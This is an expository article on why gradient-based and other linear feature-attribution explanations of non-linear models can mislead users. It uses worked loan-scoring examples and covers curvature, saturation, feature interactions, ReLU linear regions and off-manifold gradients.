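# Linear Sensitivity Explanations of Non-Linear Models and Why They Can Mislead Users

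## What a linear sensitivity explanation says

A linear sensitivity explanation describes a machine-learning model's output at one input by giving each feature a single rate of change, as if the model were linear there. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's chance of repaying a loan at 50%. A linear sensitivity explanation might be that the chance rises by 2.5 percentage points for each extra thousand dollars of income and falls by 5 points for each extra thousand dollars of debt. Researchers call these explanations "post-hoc", because a separate procedure produces them after training, and "local", because each concerns one input. Local post-hoc methods are still the most prominent way to explain a model's output, according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025).

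Most models that people want explained are non-linear. If the bank's model is one of them, the two rates in its explanation hold only for very small changes around that one applicant, but a reader may well be thinking of a large change or a different applicant.

### Slopes and the straight-line approximation

A model, for this purpose, is a function f. It takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), the features, and returns an output f(x), such as a score or the probability of a class. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

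f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

An extra thousand dollars of income changes a linear model's output by the same amount for every applicant, whatever their income or debt. In a non-linear model, the effect of changing a feature depends on the size of the change, the starting point or the other features.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) illustrates this with an example from a survey by Miller. Someone who thinks a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings will hardly change their mind if they hear that it has three wings, since it probably lost one. If they hear that it has two, they may decide it is a fly. They will believe it is a spider only if it has both eight legs and no wings. No single weight for wings or for legs describes how that feature affects the person's belief.

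The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each feature, taken at one input:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

Each entry in the gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one feature. The output rises as the feature increases if the slope is positive and falls if it is negative, and the size of the slope is how fast the output changes. The gradient changes from input to input unless the model is linear, in which case it is the list of weights.

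To get from slopes to a prediction, one uses the first-order Taylor approximation:

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·h

Here h is the list of changes to the features, and the dot means multiplying each slope by its change and adding the products. Geometrically, this replaces the model's curved surface with the flat plane that touches it at x. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, notes that the plane is the best linear approximation to the model in an infinitesimal region around x, and that its predictions are faithful only in a tiny region. For a smooth model, the error grows roughly with the square of the size of the change.

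### Three questions about one loan

A made-up lender with two features is enough to show what the slopes are good for. The lender first computes a score from income and debt, both in thousands of dollars:

s = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 1

It then turns the score into a probability of repayment with the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Unlike the score, the probability is not a linear function of the features. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 15 has a score of 0 and a probability of 50%. The slopes of the score are the weights, 0.1 and −0.2. To get the slopes of the probability, we multiply the weights by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for this applicant. The results, 0.025 and −0.05, are the 2.5 and 5 percentage points in the opening example.

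A user may want to know how the output changes when an input changes slightly, and here the slopes give very accurate predictions. Based on the slopes, an extra thousand dollars of income should raise the probability from 50% to 52.5%, and the model's actual output is 52.50%. A thousand dollars less debt should raise it from 50% to 55%, and the actual output is 54.98%.

The applicant is more likely to ask about a realistic change, such as paying off ten thousand dollars of the debt. For that change, the slope predicts a probability of 100%, but the model gives 88.1%. If the applicant clears the whole debt, the slope predicts 125%, which is not a valid probability, and the model gives 95.3%.

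The user may instead ask how much each feature contributed to the output. Answering this requires a reference point, because contributions explain the difference between two outputs. Suppose the reference is an applicant who earns 50 thousand and owes 5 thousand, and whose probability is 95.3%. Our applicant earns ten thousand less and owes ten thousand more. For the score, the weights give a contribution of −1 for income and −2 for debt, and the total of −3 equals the gap between the two applicants' scores. For the probability, the same calculation gives −25 points for income and −50 for debt, a total of −75 points, but the actual gap is only 45.3 points.

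| | Score, from slopes | Score, actual | Probability, from slopes | Probability, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge: income up by 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +2.5 points | +2.5 points |
| Realistic change: debt down by 10 | +2 | +2 | +50 points | +38.1 points |
| Contributions: gap to the reference applicant | −3 | −3 | −75 points | −45.3 points |

For a linear model, one set of coefficients serves all three purposes, given a reference point for the contributions. Mucsányi and colleagues make the same point under the heading "Local = Global": the effect of a small nudge is the feature's coefficient, the effect of switching the feature off is the coefficient times the feature's value, and the distinction between small and large perturbations disappears. For a non-linear model, the slopes reliably describe only the effect of a small nudge, and they differ between applicants. At the reference applicant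 they are about 0.0045 and −0.009, less than a fifth of their values at the first applicant, although the lender applies the same formula to both.

The effect of a small change in a feature is easy to confuse with the feature's contribution to the output, since both are given as one number per feature. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. The network's gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car, not what makes it a car. The paper describes a partial remedy, which is to multiply each slope by the feature's own value. The products add up exactly to the output when the function is made of flat pieces and doubling the input doubles the output. This is true of neural networks whose only non-linear operation is ReLU (keep positive numbers, replace negative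 ones with zero) and which have no constant terms. For most other models, the higher-order terms that the linear approximation drops are not zero, so the products explain only part of the output.

The gradient still gives the true rate of change at the point, but Mucsányi and colleagues doubt whether anyone needs that rate. They call it "oddly artificial" to ask why a model made its prediction for one input compared with an infinitesimally different one. That seems right for a loan applicant, but the gradient may be enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a model reacts at all to a feature it should ignore.

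### Where gradient explanations came from

Montavon and colleagues recount that scientists were using sensitivity analysis on trained models in medical diagnosis and ecology before anyone applied it to image recognition. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues gave an early general statement of the idea for classifiers. They defined the "explanation vector" of a case as the gradient of the model's class probability at that case. They objected that existing methods ranked features for a whole dataset at once, and so could not show a user which features mattered for a particular case.

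For their main test, they trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. They then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds. Of the ten substructures chemists already knew to be toxic, nine had positive gradients. Five substructures known to detoxify had strongly negative gradients, with an average rank of 138 out of 142. The vectors also showed an exception that a global ranking would miss. Epoxides tend to make compounds mutagenic, but they had almost no such effect in steroids, as toxicologists had established long before.

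This is good evidence that gradients can carry information about what a model has learned, but it concerns only signs and averages over thousands of molecules. A chemist cannot add a hundredth of a substructure, and the test did not check how well gradients predict the effect of adding or removing a whole one.

In another demonstration, Baehrens and colleagues altered images of handwritten twos and eights in equal steps along each image's explanation vector, without recomputing the vector along the way. Many of the twos turned into eights, but some of the eights never became twos. They attributed this to those eights lying deep inside the cluster of eights.

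Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman brought the method to deep learning in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They start from a linear model of images, where the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance. They acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't apply directly to a deep network, whose class score is a highly non-linear function of the image, so they approximate the score near a given image with a first-order Taylor expansion. The result is a saliency map, a picture in which each pixel's brightness is the absolute size of its slope (the largest of the three, for a colour image). Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, which helps explain the method's appeal. Because the map discards the slope's sign, a viewer can see which pixels the score is sensitive to but not whether brightening them would raise or lower it.

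### The common attribution methods

The input gradient is one feature attribution method among several. A feature attribution is any method that assigns each input feature a score for its part in one output, and four others come up constantly:

- **LIME**, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switches parts of the input on and off at random, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to the results, counting the samples nearest the original most heavily.
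- **SmoothGrad** adds random noise to the input many times over and averages the gradients.
- **Integrated Gradients** averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, and multiplies each average slope by the distance that feature has travelled.
- **SHAP** scores a feature by how much the output changes when that feature joins a subset of the others, averaged over the possible subsets. The averaging rule is the Shapley value from game theory.

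Integrated Gradients and SHAP both meet the completeness axiom, which requires attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. In the loan example, with the reference applicant as the only baseline, both methods attribute about −15 points to income and −30 to debt, which together account for the actual gap of 45. The attributions therefore show how much each feature contributed to the gap, but not how the score would respond to a realistic change. A user might infer from the −30 points attributed to ten thousand dollars of extra debt that paying it off would gain the applicant 30 points, when it would gain 38.

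Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight explanation methods, including all those above (SHAP in its common version, KernelSHAP), amount to fitting a linear model to the original model. The methods differ in the neighbourhood over which they fit the linear model and in how they measure its error. SmoothGrad, for example, fits slopes over noisy copies of the input, and it approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero.

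Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst-case error of the best linear function over the whole input space. That error is zero if the model is itself linear and large if the model is strongly curved. Han and colleagues therefore consider it futile to ask for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

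Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a model may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no linear explanation is faithful there. They suggested estimating how well each explanation fits and showing the estimate to the user.

### Explaining uncertainty, and testing whether people understand

Users can also ask for an explanation of a model's doubt. Predictive uncertainty is a measure of how unsure a model is of its output, and for a classifier the usual choice is the entropy of its predicted class probabilities p₁, …, p_K:

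H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when the model gives one class all the probability, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. With natural logarithms, the loan applicant at 50% has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two classes, and the reference applicant at 95.3% has 0.19.

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) points out that even logistic regression, which many people consider inherently interpretable, has an uncertainty that is non-linear in the inputs. In the loan example, entropy peaks at a probability of 50%, where its slope with respect to every input is zero. A linear sensitivity explanation of the model's uncertainty about the 50% applicant would therefore score both income and debt at zero, even though the model is least certain about this applicant and a large enough change in either input would make it much more certain. The paper also includes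 a user study in which people who saw sensitivity-based examples did worse than people who saw randomly chosen ones.

Studies of that sort often measure understanding by forward simulation, in which a person predicts what the model will do on a new input, because someone who understands a system should be able to anticipate its output. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 participants to look at a network's results on example images, in half the cases with saliency maps, and then to predict whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in another image. This is a demanding test for a gradient, because a new photograph differs from the examples in nearly every pixel, and by much more than the small changes a gradient describes.

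### Rudin's warning

Antorán and colleagues cite Rudin (2018) when they caution that linear explanations of non-linear models can mislead. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin criticizes the broader practice of building an opaque model and then a simpler one to explain it. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the opaque version. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong has no good reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

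Rudin's main example is a linear stand-in for COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs, found that the fitted model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A stand-in can reproduce a model's outputs well while relying on different features. Rudin would prefer to call such stand-ins "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and wants people to use models simple enough to need no stand-in for high-stakes decisions.

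The argument applies to gradients with one adjustment. A stand-in model like ProPublica's can be wrong about the user's own case, whereas a gradient is exact at the input where it is computed and becomes inaccurate as the user moves away from it. A gradient also has no agreement rate like Rudin's 90%, because agreement has to be counted over a set of inputs and a gradient doesn't specify one.

Mittelstadt and colleagues take a milder view of approximations than Rudin does. They compare them to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well because engineers know where it breaks down. They say a local approximation can be extremely useful to experts who know its limits but can mislead people who don't. On that view, the figures of 2.5 and 5 points could mislead the bank's applicant, who isn't told that they work well for a change of $1,000 but poorly for a change of $10,000.

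## How curvature, saturation and interactions break the approximation

How far a slope remains useful depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves. If that rate has a limit, we can calculate a distance within which the slope is safe to use. Some models have no such limit, and in others the limit is so loose that the calculated distance is smaller than any change a person would make.

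### How far a slope holds

A curvature bound is a number β that limits how fast the gradient can change as the input moves. For any two inputs x and y,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖

where the double bars mean ordinary straight-line length. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* uses this condition to define a class of models whose gradients do carry information about other inputs. The condition also caps the error of the straight-line approximation:

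|f(x + h) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·h| ≤ (β/2)‖h‖²

On the straight line from x to x + h, the gradient a fraction t of the way along differs from its value at x by at most βt‖h‖. Multiplying this by the line's length, ‖h‖, and integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 shows that the linear approximation's error is at most (β/2)‖h‖². Doubling the change therefore quadruples the largest possible error.

Now suppose a user changes one feature by an amount t, and the feature's slope is g. The predicted change in the output is gt, and the true change lies within (β/2)t² of it. The true change must have the predicted sign as long as that error is smaller than |gt|, which is to say as long as

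|t| < 2|g|/β

Beyond a distance of 2|g|/β, the linear prediction may get even the direction of the effect wrong. No better guarantee is possible, because the function gt − (β/2)t², with g positive, rises from zero, peaks at t = g/β, returns to zero at 2g/β and is negative from then on. A user who wants the size of the change to be within 10% of the prediction can go only a tenth as far, to 0.2|g|/β.

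For the applicant at 50%, the probability of repayment rises by 0.05 for each thousand dollars of debt paid off. Under the lender's formula, that slope never changes by more than about 0.0038 per thousand dollars. Only one feature is changing, so we can use this figure as β, which gives a safe distance of about $26,000. The applicant owes $15,000, so the slope has the right sign for any repayment they could make, but the 10% guarantee holds only up to $2,600.

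Imagine a second lender whose model gives the same applicant the same 50% and the same slope for debt, but with a β of 0.4, about a hundred times larger. The safe distance falls to $250. It takes very little to produce such a β. Suppose that when the applicant pays off t thousand dollars, the second model's probability is

0.5 + 0.00625 × sin(8t)

This probability stays within 0.7 points of 50%, but its slope at t = 0 is 0.05. Going by that slope, repaying $500 should add 2.5 points, but it actually lowers the probability by about half a point. The two lenders would report the same slope for debt, and the applicant would have no way to tell which kind of model produced it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that one can even change a model's gradient at a point without changing its predictions on a given sample.

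Mittelstadt and colleagues use "curvature" to describe the problem that a classifier's sensitivity to a variable may vary with how much the variable changes. Their example is a bee that loses one wing or two. They point out that sensitivity is well defined only as the size of the change tends to zero, where it equals the gradient. But using the gradient amounts to fitting a linear model to a "domain of size 0", and they warn that the result may be very unstable and have little predictive power. In their account, any linear approximation trades off its simplicity, its accuracy and the size of the region it describes. The gradient is as simple and accurate as a linear approximation can be, but the region it describes has no size.

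A straight-line prediction can be too high or too low, so a user can't correct for the error by discounting every slope. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a logistic regression puts Alice's risk at 10% and Bob's at 25%. Both learn that a feature has a coefficient of 1.61, which means that one more unit multiplies the odds by five. The extra unit takes Alice to 35.7% and Bob to 62.5%, so only Bob crosses the 50% threshold for high risk. If we convert the coefficient into the slope of the probability at each person's starting risk, the straight-line predictions are 24.5% for Alice and 55.2% for Bob. Both are too low because the S-shaped curve gets steeper up to 50%, whereas the loan applicant's prediction was too high because the curve flattens above 50%.

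### Saturation

When a feature's slope is zero, the safe distance is also zero, yet the score of zero looks like a clear finding that the feature doesn't matter.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, give a minimal example with one feature and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a model has only one feature, x, and its output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, so a linear estimate based on it misses this change entirely. If the estimate instead uses the gradient at x = 0, which is 1, the predicted change is 2, twice the true change.

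Sundararajan and colleagues use the example to show that gradients violate a requirement they call Sensitivity. Under this requirement, if an input differs from a baseline in only one feature and the two outputs differ, that feature should get a non-zero score. They report that this violation leads gradients to highlight irrelevant features in real images.

Smooth models flatten out as well. In a logistic regression, the slope of the probability with respect to the score is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so every feature looks unimportant when the model is confident. Explaining the score instead of the probability solves this for logistic regression, but not for a deep network, where units in any layer can saturate. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives the example of recurrent networks, whose memory units have sigmoid and tanh gates with vanishing gradients.

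Changing each feature by a realistic amount and rerunning the model, instead of relying on gradients, would work for the one-feature example but can fail when features interact. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, both slopes are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged because the other is enough to keep it at 1. The output falls only if both inputs are lowered. Similarly, if either of two guarantors could repay a loan, removing one makes no difference, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the bank doesn't care about guarantors.

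Shrikumar and colleagues also give an example at the edge of a flat stretch, using a single ReLU with a constant term of −10, so that its output is ReLU(x − 10). The slope jumps from 0 just below x = 10 to 1 just above it. The remedy that Montavon and colleagues described, multiplying each slope by the feature's value, makes this jump larger. The product goes from 0 at x = 9.99 to 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01. The method assigns the remaining −10 to the constant term, so a user who sees only the features' scores won't know about it.

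### Interactions

The second problem that Mittelstadt and colleagues raise is dependence between variables. The simplest case is a model that multiplies two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂

When a function multiplies two features, the slope for each feature is the value of the other. At (0, 0) both slopes are therefore zero, and moving either feature alone changes nothing, however far it moves. Moving both to 1 raises the output to 1, and moving both to 10 raises it to 100. This function has a β of 1, so the bound allows an error of at most 1 for the move to (1, 1), and the actual error is 1.

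The linear approximation also omits the interaction term when the slopes aren't zero. If the output is the product of two features, the slopes at (2, 3) are 3 and 2, so the approximation predicts that adding 1 to each feature will add 5 to the output. The actual increase is 6. The missing 1 is the product of the two changes, which an explanation with one number per feature can't represent.

Methods that switch features on and off, such as LIME, have the same problem. A linear function of ten on/off features has only 11 numbers to set, too few to match every possible model on all 1,024 combinations. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that LIME, SHAP and similar methods differ in which combinations they give the most weight, and that no choice is better than the others in advance.

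Interactions between words are common in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" from a film review. Methods that score each word separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". But when the researchers masked "never" and left "fails" in place, the model's score for the sentence went from positive to negative. Someone who saw only the word scores might wrongly expect the model to treat "fails" as praise in other reviews.

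To find out how much such cases matter, Kang and colleagues built a method that also scores combinations of words or sentences. They then tested how well different explanations could reconstruct a language model's output when random parts of the input were masked. On long inputs, their method did up to 20% better than methods that give each feature a single score. The gain was real but moderate, and they had chosen datasets that require a model to combine information. So one score per word may be a fair summary of many inputs, though a bad one for a phrase like "never fails".

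Reporting second derivatives as well makes the approximation exact for x₁x₂, because the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere and supplies the missing term. This fails for ReLU networks, as Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmoothHess*. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, whatever interactions they contain.

*Explaining Explanations* (2020), a paper on feature interactions in deep networks, gives an example that combines several of these difficulties. It uses a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), whose output is high if exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. The network is saturated at all four realistic inputs, so the second derivatives there are zero. Even Integrated Gradients, which also uses gradients at points other than the input, gives the features the same scores when both are on as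 when both are off.

### Borders in a ReLU network

A ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network is exactly linear, as *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) explains, and the gradient predicts every change without error. The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a linear region with flat sides. A unit switches at the region's border, where the slopes can jump, so no finite β holds for the whole network.

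Here is a network of two ReLU units that computes XOR:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1)

Both slopes are 0 when x + y is below 0, 1 when it is between 0 and 1, and −1 when it is above 1. At (0.25, 0.25), the output is 0.5 and both slopes are 1. If we raise x to 0.75, x + y reaches 1, where the slopes change, and the predicted output of 1 is still correct. If we raise x to 1, the prediction is 1.25 but the true output is 0.75. If we raise both features to 1, the prediction is 2 but the true output is 0.

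An input almost never lies exactly on a border, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) notes, so the gradient nearly always exists. But the gradient gives no indication of how close the border is. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, derive the distance:

distance to the border = the smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all the units

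where z is the number that a unit receives before it applies the ReLU. In the XOR example, this gives 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

Lee and colleagues applied the formula to a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 98% accuracy. The median distance from an image to the border of its region was 0.0006, and each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different region. For the median image, changing only the most sensitive pixel by 0.0053 was enough to reach the border. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is between one and two of the 255 steps from black to white. A training method designed to enlarge the regions increased both medians about tenfold or more without reducing accuracy, but the first was still only 0.0092.

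Regions this small seem to be normal. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained digit classifiers of various shapes and found that the average distance to the nearest border, multiplied by the number of neurons, stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 throughout training. For a network with 1,000 neurons, that is a distance of about 0.0004 to 0.0015.

Crossing one border may hardly change the slopes if only one unit out of a thousand switches, and a surface of many tiny flat pieces can still be nearly flat overall. Users need to know how wrong the slopes are after many crossings. Torop and colleagues measured this by picking random points within a given radius of each image and comparing the network's score for the predicted class with the straight-line prediction. The table shows the square roots of their mean squared errors for MNIST and for CIFAR-10,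 a dataset of small colour photographs.

| Radius | Typical error, MNIST | Typical error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 2.2 |

The errors double each time the radius doubles, whereas they would quadruple if the network curved gently away from the plane. This suggests that the slopes were already wrong, for changes of this size, at the smallest radius tested. Averaging the gradient over nearby points, as SmoothGrad does, cut the mean squared error on MNIST at radius 1 from 0.067 to 0.0004. So a plane could describe this neighbourhood quite well if its slopes came from the averaged gradient rather than the gradient at the centre.

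### Uncertainty in a logistic regression

No network is needed for a linear explanation to fail badly. The lender's logistic regression will do, if the user asks about the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. Let z be the score and p the probability of repayment. With two classes, the entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The slope of the entropy with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

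dH/dz = −z × p(1 − p)

For the applicant at 50%, where z = 0, this gives the slope of zero noted earlier. It remains small nearby.

Suppose an applicant earns 41 thousand dollars and owes 15 thousand. The score is 0.1, the probability is 52.5% and the entropy is 0.692, just under the maximum of 0.693. The slope of the entropy with respect to the score is −0.0249. The applicant wants to know how much the score must rise to bring the entropy down to 0.2, where the probability is about 95%. The entropy has to fall by 0.492, so the linear estimate of the required rise is 0.492/0.0249, or about 19.7, while the actual rise required is about 2.8.

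In dollars, the linear estimate is that the applicant needs to earn $197,000 more, when $28,000 more would be enough. For debt, the estimate is that the applicant must pay off about $99,000, which is impossible for someone who owes $15,000. Paying off about $14,200 would be enough, so an applicant who relied on the explanation would wrongly rule out paying down debt.

The size of the error depends heavily on the starting point:

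| Starting score | Entropy | Slope | Linear estimate of distance to 0.2 | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | none | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.692 | −0.025 | 19.7 | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.663 | −0.118 | 3.94 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 0.582 | −0.197 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.365 | −0.210 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

At a score of 1, the estimate is almost perfect because two errors happen to cancel: the curve is steeper than the line over the first part of the distance and flatter over the rest. At a score of 2, the estimate is too short. The errors are worst at scores near zero, where users are most likely to ask why the model is unsure.

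The linear approximation can also get the sign of a change wrong. An applicant who earns $39,000 and owes $15,000 has a score of −0.1, where the slope of the entropy is +0.0249. This slope implies that more income makes the model less certain. That is true of the first $1,000, which raises the score to 0, but the second $1,000 brings the entropy back to where it started, and any further income lowers it below that. The safe-distance formula gives almost exactly this limit. The entropy has a β of 0.25, so the sign is safe for a change in score of up to 2 × 0.0249/0.25, or about 0.2, which is $2,000 of income.

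### "The gradient is correct for what it measures"

A defender of gradients could reply that the gradient is correct in each of these examples. It is the exact rate of change at the point, and anyone who applies it to a large change in the input is misusing it.

Gradients can be very useful for finding which direction of change matters. Torop and colleagues used them to attack image classifiers, moving each image a fixed distance in the direction that the gradient indicated would most reduce the probability of the predicted class. On MNIST, moves of length 1.25 changed the network's classification of 81.5% of the images, compared with 1% for random moves of the same length. The gradient was an excellent guide to direction even at distances where it predicted the size of the effect poorly. But while an attacker can run the network on the altered image to see if the attack worked, a loan applicant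 usually can't rerun the bank's model to check the effect of a change.

An engineer checking whether a model reacts to a forbidden feature can take a non-zero gradient as proof that it does. A gradient of zero does not rule this out, because the model may be saturated or may use the feature only in combination with another.

In the second half of the reply, the user is blamed for a mistake that the explanation gives them no way to avoid. As Mittelstadt and colleagues say, an approximation is useful to people who know its limits, but they add that researchers have generally avoided testing approximations and mapping those limits. A slope of 5 points per thousand dollars was safe for a repayment of any size at the first lender, but only for one under $400 at the second. The applicant could use the slope properly if the bank also supplied a curvature bound or a range over which it had checked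 the slope, but a linear sensitivity explanation includes neither.

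## Gradients that point away from realistic inputs

Slopes can mislead a user even when the model is linear and they hold over any distance. Each slope describes a change in one feature while all the others stay fixed, but real features tend to change together. For example, an applicant who gets a raise also pays more tax, so the slope for income with tax held fixed describes a change that doesn't happen to real applicants.

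Realistic inputs lie in a region of input space called the data manifold. A model's training examples all lie on this manifold, so training does little to determine how the model behaves elsewhere. The gradient still includes slopes in directions that lead off the manifold, and a user who sees only the list of slopes can't tell how much of the gradient points in those directions.

### Two models that agree on every applicant

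Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once from the application form (x₁) and once from payroll records (x₂), and the two figures always match. Every realistic input then lies on the line x₁ = x₂. Here are two models the lender might use:

A(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

B(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂

If both figures equal t, both models return t, so no test on real applicants could tell them apart. But A's gradient is (0.5, 0.5) and B's is (3, −2). A raise of 1 increases both figures by 1, which increases the output of either model by 1, but an applicant who saw B's gradient might conclude that a higher payroll income counts against them.

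We can split each gradient into a part along the data and a part across it. The part along the line has the average of the two slopes in both places, and the part across is what remains:

(3, −2) = (0.5, 0.5) + (2.5, −2.5)

For A, the part of the gradient across the line is zero. The part along the line must be the same for both models, because it is the rate at which the output changes as an applicant moves along the line. Realistic data do not constrain the part across the line, because adding any nonzero multiple of x₁ − x₂ to a model changes its gradient without changing its output for any applicant.

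Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give an example with taxes. If everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, a bank can add any multiple of (0.4 × income − tax) to its score. This changes the weights for income and tax without changing anyone's score. They conclude that a bank's explanations can't prove that its model treats applicants fairly.

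In real data, the records would disagree for a few applicants, which would give the training procedure some information about the part of the gradient that points away from realistic inputs. That information would be poor because it would come from a handful of small discrepancies, many of them probably typing errors.

Methods that average the gradient over several inputs have the same problem. For an applicant at (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients scores B's two features at 3 and −2. The scores add up to 1, as the completeness axiom requires, but the split between them is arbitrary. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports a similar case with time series. It compares two models that agree on all realistic data, but one has a non-zero slope for a variable that is irrelevant to the prediction. All four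 gradient methods tested, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, gave that variable a non-zero score.

### Why more features make it worse

When the data lie on a curved surface, the tangent space takes the place of the line. This is the flat space that touches the surface at the input. The on-manifold part of a gradient is its projection onto the tangent space, and the off-manifold part is the perpendicular remainder.

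For images, nearly all directions lead away from realistic inputs, compared with one of the two in the lender's example. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the set of natural images in one CIFAR-10 class has only about 20 dimensions, although each image consists of 3,072 numbers.

Anders and colleagues proved that for any model with bounded slopes, and any choice of target slopes for each input, there is another model that gives the same output on every realistic input and has almost exactly the target slopes. If the data have k dimensions out of d and all slopes are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference between the target slopes and the second model's slopes is at most k/d. This is because the second model has to keep the original slopes in the k directions along the data,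 where each squared difference is at most 1, but can match the target slopes perfectly in the other d − k directions. With 20 dimensions out of 3,072, the bound is about 0.007.

This establishes that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, using images whose tangent space they knew exactly. They trained a generative model on handwritten digits and used it to generate a new dataset lying on a 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space. They then trained a classifier on these images and measured the length of each gradient's on-manifold part as a fraction of the gradient's full length. For a random direction, this fraction would be about √(10/1,024), or 0.1. The classifier's gradients averaged 0.31, so they were clearly related to the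 data. But by Pythagoras, a gradient with a fraction of 0.31 has an off-manifold part 95% as long as the whole gradient.

When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the same images to 256 by 256 pixels, which adds features without adding dimensions to the data, the fraction fell for every method they tested.

More accurate models don't necessarily have gradients that point toward realistic inputs. Bordt and colleagues constructed a classification problem that a network solves with no test errors, yet its gradient lies in the tangent space for nearly half of the inputs and is perpendicular to it for nearly all the rest. In their digit experiment, the gradients were at first no better aligned with the data than random. They became more aligned early in training, then less aligned as the network fitted the labels more closely.

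### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Off-manifold slopes help explain how this is possible. Suppose an image model has 3,072 slopes, one for each pixel value, and each of size 0.01. If we change every pixel value by 0.03 in the direction that raises the output, the small effects add up to 0.92. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the output by about 0.02. The first kind of change looks like faint noise to a person, because natural images don't vary that way. In the CLUE paper, Antorán and colleagues found that steps along the gradient of a model's uncertainty produced similarly noisy digits.

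Salvatore and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of regions of image space. They found that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. A region that large passes close to almost any image, including images of other things. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to fool. But even in the most robust networks, only a few classes had regions with nearly as few dimensions as natural images.

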